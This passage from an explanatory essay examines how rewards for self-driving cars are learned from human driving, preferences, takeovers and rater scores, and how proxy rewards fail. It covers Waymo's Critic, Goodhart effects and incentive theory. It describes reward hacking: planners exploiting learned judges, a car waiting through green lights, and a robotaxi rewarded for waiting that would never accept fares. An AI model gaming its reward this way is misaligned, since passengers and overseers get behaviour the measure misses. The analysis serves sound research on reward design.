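Public reputation includes the views of people outside the car, and it can decide whether a company survives. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its reputation in less than a month. Koopman (2023) covered the events as they happened, on the blog that published *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency*.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran the pedestrian over and stopped with them underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging them about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

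The public version of Cruise's crash report left out the dragging. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits over the crash and disclosed the dragging in its order. Cruise published its own account the same day and stopped driverless operations in every city within days. By February 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that the company would be shut down.

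The crash and the company's handling of it both contributed, but nobody can say exactly how much each mattered. Koopman thought the underlying problems were in Cruise's safety culture, beyond its disclosure of one crash. He had also found that 31 of the 39 crashes Cruise reported to the federal government for July and August were missing from California's database, though the company may not have had to report them there. An earlier crash that August, in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph, had no comparable effect.

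Cruise's reputation would have given an engineer very little to use as a reward. The company kept its permits for 22 days after the crash. If 200 cars each drove ten hours a day, they made about 1.6 billion decisions before the penalty arrived, almost none of which had anything to do with it. Some of the conduct that mattered most was by the company's staff, and no change to the driving policy could have corrected that. The outcome also depended on chance. If the first driver had not hit the pedestrian, the same flawed software would have kept its good reputation for longer.

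A penalty of any size would have indicated to the learning algorithm only that something had gone badly wrong. Koopman's analysis of the crash was more useful. He argued that the robotaxi could have slowed while the pedestrian was still in the crosswalk, or stopped when it was clear that the other car might hit the pedestrian. After the impact, it needed to determine whether anyone was underneath it before moving. Cruise said the car had pulled over to avoid causing further danger on the road, which would have been sensible after a minor collision with another car.

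## Learning the objective from human driving and judgement

To get more out of people's judgement than a single star rating per ride, researchers have collected recordings of how people drive, choices between drives, moments when a safety driver takes over, and scores for short clips. They usually fit a formula or a neural network to this data so the car can calculate a reward at every step without asking anyone.

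### Working backwards from how people drive

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the Google Maps study, looks for a reward function under which people's recorded driving would be a good choice. In the simplest version, the designer lists the features that might matter and an algorithm finds a weight for each.

Suppose a commuter can choose between a main road that takes 18 minutes with six stops and a back road that takes 21 minutes with none. The designer assumes a penalty of one point per minute and w points per stop. The total penalty is then 18 + 6w for the main road and 21 for the back road. The commuter takes the back road, so 18 + 6w must be more than 21, and w must be more than 0.5.

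That choice fits a w of 0.6 and a w of 600 equally well, though a car with a w of 600 would drive for hours to avoid a single stop. If roadworks later lengthen the back road to 25 minutes and the commuter switches to the main road, w must also be below about 1.17. Close decisions like these narrow the range of possible weights, but most driving probably doesn't, because almost any sensible weights would predict it.

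The list of features can also be incomplete. If the commuter really took the back road to avoid a frightening junction, the algorithm would still attribute the choice to stops, because it has no other feature to explain it. The car would then avoid stops everywhere and drive through frightening junctions.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding shaping rewards that cancel out over a drive. In *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) groups reward functions that specify the same objective and asks whether a given kind of data is enough to recover the best policy. Ambiguity is a problem when reward functions fit the recorded driving equally well but favour different actions in other situations. A driver who always stays two seconds behind the car in front may want room to stop, gentle braking or lower fuel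 use, and any of these can explain the gap on an open road. But if another car cuts in and halves the gap, a car that learned to keep room to stop would brake at once, while one that learned to brake gently would drop back slowly.

More data helps only with the kinds of choices recorded in it, so we can't learn how much people mind late braking even from millions of recorded routes.

### A more cautious car than its passenger

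Even a car that perfectly reproduced someone's driving might not drive the way they want as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode through parts of it as passengers, with the car driving in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it.

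Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but they mostly believed they were choosing their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was closest. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, when the car was replaying that student's own driving.

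The preference for caution depended on the situation. It was significant on two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast, and turning left at a traffic light. On another lane-changing task, where several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

This is a small study of mostly 18- to 24-year-olds, and its statistical test seems to treat about 60 task ratings from 15 people as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. That could bias the result either way, but passengers who feel every hard stop seem more likely to want more caution, not less. The study also found that people misjudge their own driving style, which is a problem for a company that plans to ask customers to pick "drives like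 me" from a menu.

Later research on driving style has not always dealt with this difference. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took recordings of people driving in a particular style, such as an aggressive one, and rewarded a driving model for staying close to them:

reward = −(a × average distance from the human's path + b × distance from its end point)

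Here a and b are weights that the designers chose. The researchers report that the model's driving became more aggressive, as they intended. But the reward measures how closely the car copies a driver, so it doesn't test whether that driver would enjoy riding in it. *DriveDPO* (2025) also objects that the method concentrates on style without explicitly considering safety. If the recorded drivers followed other cars too closely, the model would learn to do the same.

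### Choosing between two drives

Comparisons avoid the gap between driving and being driven, because people can judge drives that they would never produce themselves. Shi and Knox's questions assumed that a person always picks the drive with the higher return. The Bradley-Terry formula, which most preference learning uses, assumes only that they usually do:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(G(B) − G(A)))

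G is the return, and e is about 2.718. The probability is 50% when the two returns are equal and approaches 100% as A's return rises further above the other.

Suppose drive A takes 20 minutes with three hard brakes, and drive B takes 23 minutes with none. If each minute subtracts 1 point and each hard brake subtracts 1.5, A's return is −24.5 and B's is −23. The formula predicts that 82% of people will choose B. If only 70% do, the penalty for braking is too high, and a penalty of 1.28 would match the answers exactly. An algorithm adjusts the weights using thousands of pairs at once to find the ones that make people's actual choices most probable.

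The example assumes a value for the penalty on each minute of travel. In this formula, that penalty also determines how consistent people's choices are, since it implies that 73% would choose a trip one minute shorter and otherwise identical. To check this, the designer would need to include pairs of trips that differ only in duration.

The formula also doesn't distinguish an uncertain population from a divided one. A 70% vote for B could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the gentle drive, or that 70% would always choose it and 30% never would. A single fitted penalty is a reasonable compromise in the first case but may suit nobody in the second.

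A designer can replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in the whole trajectory and outputs its return. The designer then doesn't have to list features, but the network needs far more comparisons and can learn accidental patterns in them.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tuned a driving model directly on preferences, without a separate reward function. Their model, from Waymo and Carnegie Mellon, proposes 12 paths the car could take. For each pair of preferred and rejected paths, tuning makes the preferred path more likely than it was originally and the rejected path less likely. The return in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the path's new probability to its original one, times a constant. Suppose the constant is 1, and tuning raises the preferred path from 10% to 15% and lowers the rejected one from 20% to 16%. The ratios are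 then 1.5 and 0.8, so the tuned model implies a 1.5/(1.5 + 0.8) = 65% chance that the preferred path would be chosen, up from 50% before tuning.

The tuning raised the model's score against human ratings by 11.94%, but the choices it trained on came from a vision-language model, an AI system that works with both images and text, rather than from people. This system used camera pictures and overhead drawings of the 12 paths to pick the best one, and the researchers paired that path with each of the other 11.

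The human ratings are good evidence that these machine-made choices were useful, but the choices still leave out a lot. A path that hits a pedestrian and a path that is slightly slow are each compared with the same preferred path, but never with each other. If all 12 paths are bad, the least bad one still counts as preferred.

### Rewarding distance between takeovers

A safety driver's decision to take control is another source of human judgement. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues rewarded a real car only for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over. The car had one camera and started with no knowledge of driving, and it learned to follow a lane in a handful of attempts.

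A safety driver took over when the car was about to do something wrong, and the learning algorithm estimated, for each situation, how much farther the car would get before a takeover. The reward needed no map or definition of a lane, and the objective included anything that would alarm a safety driver, whether or not an engineer had thought of it.

A reward based on distance driven without a takeover ignores anything the driver tolerates. If two cars each cover 250 metres without a takeover, they earn the same reward even if one weaves the whole way. As with miles per disengagement, the score also depends on how readily the driver takes over. The reward also becomes less informative as the car improves, because a car that needs help once in 20,000 miles learns almost nothing from an ordinary day's driving.

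### Scores for five-second paths

Waymo has published more detailed judgements, in which trained raters score short pieces of driving. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds in the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. A rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater then chooses three and scores each out of ten.

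Every path starts with ten points. It loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. Taken literally, these rules give a path with a single safety fault an 8, although Waymo treats 6 as the minimum for a safe path, so the scores must depend heavily on the raters' discretion. The designers also chose the five categories, which cover nothing about how the ride feels except sudden braking.

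To score a new path that no rater has seen, the researchers measure how far it is from the rated ones. This gives the Rater Feedback Score. Three seconds ahead, a path can differ from a rated one by up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road and still get the rater's full mark. Five seconds ahead, the allowances are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink by up to half at low speeds. Outside the allowance, the mark falls quickly:

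score = rater's mark × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowance, in whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose a car with the full allowance follows a path rated 10, but is 6 metres behind it after three seconds and 7 metres behind after five. At three seconds, d is 6/4 = 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At five seconds the car is within the allowance and scores 10. The average is 6.6. The full method takes the best match among the three rated paths at each time, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

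A few human marks can therefore score any number of paths, which makes them usable as a training reward. *Poutine* (2025), the driving model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, learned from recorded driving and then trained on this score. Its result on the test recordings rose from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu and colleagues report a smaller gain for another entry that trained in a similar way but was rewarded for staying close to the recorded human path. This is consistent with the raters' marks containing something that imitation misses, but the two models also differed in their training data and in other ways. Poutine was also tested on the same measure it trained on, so its small gain shows closer agreement with the scoring formula, not necessarily better driving.

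The formula doesn't account for the positions of other road users. If a rater gives a 10 to a path that passes a cyclist with a metre to spare, a path 90 centimetres closer is still within the three-second allowance and can also get a 10. A sensible path that no rater chose may get a 4, the same score as a path that matches one a rater marked 1, or a right turn when all three rated paths turn left. Equal scores give a learning algorithm no basis for preferring one of these paths to another.

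The raters also can't see what their preferred path would have led to. They watch it against a recording in which other road users do what they originally did, so a cyclist that the path would have forced to stop rides on. The path also ends too early to show later consequences, such as the car facing a bus ten seconds after squeezing past a delivery van. Waymo tested paths this way because realistic simulation of the sensors takes too much computing power.

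### The Waymo Critic

Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to judge more of its cars' driving than human raters could. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles that the cars drive each week and tens of billions more in simulation. The company says it tuned the Critic to catch problems ranging from safety and traffic law to how smoothly the car takes a turn and "how comfortable the braking feels".

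Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, explains how the company uses these judgements. A large version of the Critic produces training material for smaller, more efficient versions, which then review the driving logs. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. The Critic also helps run reinforcement learning in the simulator, where the software receives rewards and penalties for its actions.

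Neither account lists what the Critic scores or the weight each item gets, such as how a harsh brake compares with a late arrival. Both also omit whether the Critic learned from human ratings like those in the public dataset, and how often its scores match people's judgements. It is unclear whether its score is the whole reward in reinforcement learning or one part of a longer formula. An outsider can tell that comfort counts, but can't judge whether it is weighted heavily enough.

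Waymo writes that without a robust Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The Critic reduces that risk but may not remove it, because Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model misreads the signals on a school bus, the car may drive past and the Critic may not flag the error. The Critic also checks repairs, so if it can't detect a fault in the logs, it can't detect whether the repair fixed it. Waymo has other safeguards, including human experts, feedback from riders and communities, and a separate onboard system that checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic law. The cameras on Austin's school buses are a more independent check than any of these, because Waymo doesn't run them.

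### Models that write the reward, and models that give it

Language and vision models can also write the reward formula in place of an engineer. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses several vision-language models to train a simulated car. One sets the goal for the next stage of training, others write the reward code and choose the traffic conditions, and another reviews how the car drove to improve the next version. People can add to the measurements the code is allowed to use.

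This automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found among human designers, and has much the same weakness. The system needs a measure of whether a new formula is better, and the researchers suggest the share of drives that succeed. The models may include a term for harsh braking because passengers dislike it, but if dropping that term raises the success rate, the process will favour dropping it.

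A model can instead give the reward itself. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small vision-language model to score a path from a camera image, the car's speed and the navigation instruction. The model scores collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort, following the instruction and obeying the law. The training labels for the first six came from the designers' formulas. A larger AI model labelled the last, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither. Passengers supplied none of the labels.

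The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a driving model on different versions of the reward and tested the model in the CARLA simulator. The learned and rule-based rewards in the table both combine the scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort.

| Training reward | Driving score | Successful drives | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
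| Learned model's scores | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules, plus the learned scores for instructions and law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

As the car's main score rose, its comfort fell. The comfort measure is a more likely cause than misjudgement by the learned model, because comfort fell even further when exact rules gave the reward. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of their test of the reward model because nearly every path in the data got full marks for it. A term that is almost always at its maximum can't do much to counterbalance the other terms in the reward. The CARLA test uses a comfort measure on which scores can fall much further.

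Another problem with fixed rules is that good driving sometimes breaks them. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to select which of seven rules apply to a scene, and ordinary formulas to score the car on those rules. Suppose a car crosses into the next lane to get round roadworks, scoring 0 for lane keeping and 1 for each of the other six rules. With equal weights, it gets 6/7, or 0.86. If the model excludes lane keeping, the car gets 6/6, or 1.

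This system learned from annotators who watched difficult moments from human driving and judged whether the driver had behaved reasonably in the circumstances. This produced 33,577 two-second samples. When annotators approved of driving that scored low on a rule, the researchers took that as a sign that the rule didn't apply.

They then measured how often each method scores a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one, where guessing would give 50%. The tuned system got 79%, and the usual rule-based score got 58%. Without special training, general-purpose models did no better than the rules, with Gemini 3.1 at 57% and GPT-5.4 at 49%. Both are older than today's best models, which might do better, but the results suggest that a chatbot's judgements of driving clips should be checked against people's before they are used as a reward.

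Even the tuned system ranks the wrong sample higher about one time in five. It can also only switch off rules that the designers included, so it has no rule to apply when a driver frightens the passenger without breaking any of the seven. Sun and colleagues suggest using the system as a reward in future, but a car could then raise its score by getting into situations where the system switches off a rule. For example, it could pull up so close behind a parked van that it has to cross the line.

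### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A learned judge that is right most of the time can still be a bad objective to maximise. *SAFER* (2026) shows why for a driving planner that predicts the value of many possible actions and chooses among the best. Even if the predictions are right on average for every action, the prediction for the chosen action will tend to be too high, because the planner is more likely to choose actions whose value it overestimates.

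For example, suppose a planner considers 128 paths that are all really worth 5 points, and the judge's errors are independent and typically about 1 point. The winning path will appear to be worth about 7.6 points. This overestimate is harmless when all the paths are equally good, but it does harm when the largest errors fall on strange paths that the training data doesn't cover, because a planner that searches widely will keep finding them. *SAFER*'s predictions come from a model of how the road scene will develop, not from human ratings, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge trained on human data.

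The most direct recent test used simulated robots instead of cars. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) trained scorers on preferences and had a planner search for actions that they scored highly. As the planner searched harder, the robots did worse on all but one task. With a perfect scorer, searching harder hurt performance on only one task, so the search was mostly not the cause of the decline. Scorers trained on 300 human labels deteriorated fastest.

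Researchers normally test a scorer on comparisons kept out of training, but this test did not reliably show how well the scorer would judge the planner's own proposals. In a drawer task, the scorer got 88% of the comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value, which is close to random. For a hopping robot, the correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled data, yet the scorer ranked the planner's proposals fairly well, at 0.66. The labelled examples and the planner's proposals were different kinds of behaviour. A judge of driving could have the same problem if its raters saw ordinary human driving and the car then did something no human would do.

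The failures took two forms. In some tasks, the scorer's estimate rose while the robot's real performance fell, as one would expect if the planner had found behaviour that the scorer rated too highly. In others, the estimate for what the robot actually did fell as well, seemingly because the planner chose plans that looked good in advance but failed when it revised them a moment later. An engineer watching the score could notice the second kind of failure but would mistake the first for success.

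This evidence doesn't show how badly a real car would exploit a judge trained on human data. The car that waited through green lights exploited a formula written by engineers, and Jaeger and colleagues could explain why by reading it. If the judge had been a neural network, they would have had no such formula to read. On the other hand, real cars have less freedom than a planner in a simulator, and a company can limit their actions in ways that don't depend on the judge.

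*SAFER* addresses this by collecting better data where the planner is likely to go wrong. The researchers stage failures, have an expert label them, and keep updating the model on situations that the planner's own choices lead to. With a human-trained judge, raters could similarly score what the car does after training, and training could resume when their scores and the judge's diverge. This is slower than checking against old labels, but it tests the judge on how the car drives after training.

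The robot researchers' tasks came with a true reward, so they could measure exactly how wrong each learned reward model was. For complex driving, as Peng and colleagues note, the true reward is usually impossible to observe directly, and designers can only infer it by asking people questions. Gleave developed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. A designer could use it to compare reward models trained on two separate groups of raters. A large distance would mean that at least one model was wrong, or that the groups wanted different things. A small distance would suggest that noise in the ratings had little effect, but it wouldn't rule out errors shared by both groups, since they would have watched the same short clips and not been in the car.

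## Why narrow measures distort and broad measures are noisy

Travel time is easy to measure but covers only one objective, while a passenger's rating covers many but also depends on things like the fare. Employers face a similar choice when they decide what to pay people for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover, so they argued for a fixed wage instead.

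Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) uses a model of this kind to describe any performance measure with two numbers, one for its distortion and one for its risk, so that a narrow, exact measure can be compared with a broad, noisy one.

### How much value a measure can deliver

Suppose an agent divides effort among several tasks. The vector a lists the effort on each task, and f lists what a unit of effort on each is worth to the owner. The total value is f·a, the sum of each effort times its worth. The owner can't observe this value, only a measure equal to g·a plus noise with variance s², where g lists how much a unit of effort on each task raises the measure. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last.

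The owner pays the agent b for every point of the measure. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows that the agent then does best by choosing a = bg, which puts the most effort into whatever raises the measure fastest. An agent who dislikes uncertain pay also needs compensation for the noise. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model this costs ½rb²s², where r is the agent's aversion to risk. After subtracting the costs of effort and risk, the value left is:

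b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rb²s²

This is highest when b = f·g/(|g|² + rs²). With a perfect measure, the agent would choose a = f and leave ½|f|². Dividing the first result by the second gives:

share of the best achievable value = cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rs²)

The cos²θ factor, where θ is the angle between f and g, captures distortion. It equals 1 if the measure gives every task the same relative weight as the owner does, and it falls as the weights diverge. The other factor captures noise and equals 1 if there is none.

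For example, suppose an owner has five equally important objectives: a short trip, no crashes, comfort, obeying the law and consideration for other road users. Then f is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Measure | g | cos²θ | rs² | Noise factor | Share of best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Travel time and crashes | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
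| One rating | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Average of 16 ratings | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 80% |

Averaging 16 independent ratings divides the variance of the noise by 16. The average of only three ratings beats the exact measure of time and crashes, while more data cannot raise travel time above 20%. But the starting noise of 20 is an invented figure that makes ratings look better than they are. With ratings like UberX's, a company would need 9,800 per software version to detect a typical difference in driving quality.

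Gibbons explains why the measure that correlates best with value can be a poor one to reward. A division's earnings and its company's share price may move together because a recession lowers both, but paying managers for earnings could still lead them to neglect the long-term work that supports the share price. Similarly, heavy traffic lengthens trips and annoys passengers, so short trips and happy passengers would tend to go together even if passengers hated being driven in a hurry.

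### What noise costs a learning algorithm

The model fits a car only loosely, because an algorithm that maximises average return has no aversion to risk and doesn't tire from driving carefully. It values a certain 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 10 equally. Noise does mean that the algorithm needs more data, and it makes mistakes if there isn't enough.

The measures rank in the same order as in the table even if nobody is averse to risk. Suppose a company tests many small changes to its software and keeps the one with the best measured result. Each change has independent effects on the five objectives, all drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its value is the sum of those effects. The company's expected gain equals the gain from a perfect measure multiplied by the correlation between the measured and true effects of the changes. The company therefore gets 45% of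 the perfect-measure gain using travel time, 63% using time and crashes, 45% using a single rating with a noise variance of 20, and 89% using the average of 16 ratings. The order is the same because these percentages are the square roots of the shares in the table.

Even among human workers, noise doesn't reliably discourage employers from paying for results. *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2000) argues that pay for output is more common in uncertain settings. A firm that knows what its workers should be doing can assign tasks and check that they do them, while a firm that doesn't know leaves the decisions to the workers and pays for the outcome. The same reasoning seems to apply to cars. An engineer can specify how to stop at a red light but knows much less about how to get past the scene of an accident, and so has more reason to reward the outcome there,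 even if it is noisy.

### When an omission does more harm than good

In the five-objective example, a narrow measure wastes opportunities but never makes the owner worse off, because effort on one task doesn't make any other task harder. Gibbons points out that his version leaves out the potentially important case where it does. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on agents with limited attention, who neglect one task when they work harder on another. They show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when the owner can measure some of the work well.

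Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the competition between goods explicit. Suppose speed and comfort share ten units of some resource, and the value of a drive is the sum of their square roots. A car that starts with one unit of speed and nine of comfort is rewarded for speed alone:

| Speed | Comfort | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
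| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The car was too slow at first, so the early gains are real. By the third row those gains are gone, and by the fourth the owner would have been better off leaving the car as it was. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the car starts getting worse.

The effect of a narrow reward also depends on how well the car already drives. A car that has barely learned to drive is both slow and uncomfortable. If it starts with one unit each of speed and comfort, its value is 2, so even ending with ten units of speed and no comfort is an improvement. The same reward can harm a car that already drives well.

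Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed reward that omits something valuable will eventually push total value below any given level. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted good can fall far enough to bring total value below that level before the good reaches its minimum. The speed and comfort example doesn't fully meet the second condition, since comfort stops at zero and value can't fall below 3.16.

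The researchers also give assumptions that together guarantee the condition about changing the world. Each good must add less and less value per unit of resource, approaching zero. Each good's contribution to value and its use of resources must not depend on the other goods. Each extra unit of any good must use at least some minimum amount of resources.

Driving shows clear diminishing returns. On a 10 km trip, going from 30 to 40 km/h saves five minutes and adds about 4 metres to the braking distance, assuming the car brakes at 7 m/s². Going from 100 to 110 km/h saves only 33 seconds and adds about 12 metres. The independence assumption is less realistic, because a hard brake is worse for a passenger who already feels sick. But the theorem can hold without independence, because its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

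Whether omitting a good from the reward could make the car worse than no car depends on the good. Short of an injury, the least comfortable ride gives a passenger an unpleasant half-hour, so a car with no comfort term may still be better than no car, but leaving out crashes could lead to deaths. A developer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by limiting the optimisation or changing the reward.

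### When nobody can exploit a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to maximise without such precautions. They call a proxy "unhackable" if changing the policy to raise the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

A proxy can rank individual policies correctly and still misrank random mixtures of them, which makes it hard to design one that always agrees with the owner's preferences. Suppose the owner values three policies at 10, 6 and 0, and they score 10, 5 and 0 on the proxy. Both scales rank the policies in the same order. Add a fourth policy that follows the best one on a random 55% of trips and the worst one on the rest. Its average is 5.5 on both scales. The owner prefers the middle policy, at 6, but that policy scores only 5 on the proxy. Switching from the middle policy to the mixture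 would therefore raise the proxy score and make the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a car can choose its actions at random in this way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the owner does or is useless because it gives them all the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random.

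Useful unhackable proxies exist if the car can choose only from a finite list of policies. The researchers use the example of a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house. The same reasoning applies to the five equally important objectives if each is either met or not. A reward that counts four of them is unhackable, because meeting one more of the four always at least makes up for failing on the fifth. A reward that counts only three is hackable, because it favours meeting one of those three over meeting both of the others.

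The measure of time and crashes fails this standard, although it delivered 40% of the best value in the incentive model. A proxy can be hackable without causing problems in practice. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training is very unlikely to reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory discover how to solve climate change and get no reward for it, but this is too unlikely to matter in practice.

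*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids with randomly chosen rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as training optimised the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a driving reward would fail. The results suggest that a hackable proxy is often harmless, but a designer can't tell from the proxy alone whether it will be. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the possible policies, control the optimisation, or use methods that don't maximise a reward.

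### Adding measures

A designer can use travel time and ratings together. In the incentive model, an exact measure of travel time delivers 20% of the best value, and so does a single noisy rating. Using both, with the best weight on each, delivers 33%. The travel-time measure covers speed, so the owner can set the weight on the rating to serve the other four objectives. Narrow measures help most when there are few broad ones. If the owner already has the average of 16 ratings, adding travel time raises the share only from 80% to 81%.

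Each new measure also needs a suitable weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose checking the weights before an AI system goes into use, by comparing each objective's weight in the reward with the weight the owner gives it. If the owner cares equally about time, crashes and comfort, but the reward weights them 2, 1 and 0.5, the car will give comfort too little priority even though the reward includes it. This check is easier for software than for employees because engineers can often calculate exactly how a reward responds to each input. They still have to find out the owner's weights and identify any objectives the reward omits.

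Wang and Huang also argue that measurement falls behind as a system gains abilities. Their example is AI agents that use software tools, where each tool can fail alone or in combination with another. With ten tools there are 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and with forty there are 820 (40 tools and 780 pairs). If developers can run only five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91% to 24%.

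Waymo's school-bus failures fit this pattern because they came from a conflict between stopping for a bus and not blocking one. But the calculation assumes that every pair matters, and the proof assumes that at least some fixed share of pairs do. If each ability interacts with only a few others, however many the car has, the number of checks grows no faster than the number of abilities. The share of interactions that developers miss also doesn't measure the share of value they lose, because most of the missed ones may be trivial.

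An extra measure can even do harm if it rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a robotaxi earns 10 points for each completed trip, and its designer adds 0.4 points for every minute it waits at a busy pickup spot, since waiting there helps it find passengers. If a trip and the drive back take half an hour, the car earns 10 points for carrying a passenger and 12 for waiting, so it would score highest by never accepting a fare.

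Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends combining several imperfect measures, and also considers keeping them secret, choosing among them at random or deciding on them afterwards. These methods can make a measure harder for people to game, but somewhat less fair and transparent. Random choice would help less with a car, because if each drive counts only one of five measures, picked at random, the average reward is a fifth of their sum, and any loophole in the sum remains. The company would spend less on measurement, but the reward would be noisier.

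A company might do better to keep its comfort surveys out of training and use them only to check the finished software. The surveys would then remain a reliable check for a while. But if engineers keep adjusting the reward until the survey results look good, they are optimising for the surveys too, only more slowly.

### Limiting optimisation

In the speed and comfort example, the owner would be best off if the car stopped improving its speed at five units. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for when to stop. The designer treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in which the car's behaviour could change, and estimates the largest possible angle, θ, between them. Training follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit on what is possible, then moves along that limit, which may lead away from the true goal. The designer stops training when the proxy's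 gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls below half the greatest rate.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true return. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the return might start to fall under any true reward within that angle. The designer also has to know the angle, and if the estimate is too small, the rule can do as badly as no rule at all.

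Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let training continue but penalise the car for getting into situations that a trusted base policy rarely encounters. This should keep the car within the ordinary behaviour for which the proxy is a good guide. The car maximises:

proxy return − σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations is from the base policy's. For example, if cars following the base policy spend 1% of their time stopped on a ramp, raising this to 2% gives a √χ² of about 0.1, and raising it to 50% gives about 4.9. If the penalised score exceeds the base policy's score, the true return must have improved too.

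The researchers tested this in the traffic simulator where cars rewarded for average speed had avoided merging. The base policy imitated human driving. The scores below measure the true objective in thousands, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

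The penalty on unfamiliar situations made a disastrous proxy useful, achieving 84% of the improvement possible with the true objective. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the same method achieved only 11%. The penalty also discourages good policies that differ greatly from the base policy, so a car trained this way would probably keep many human habits.

These results also come from whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true objective. A car company couldn't choose a strength that way unless it could already measure what its proxy leaves out. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but the formula requires the correlation ρ, and estimating ρ takes at least a sample of true scores.

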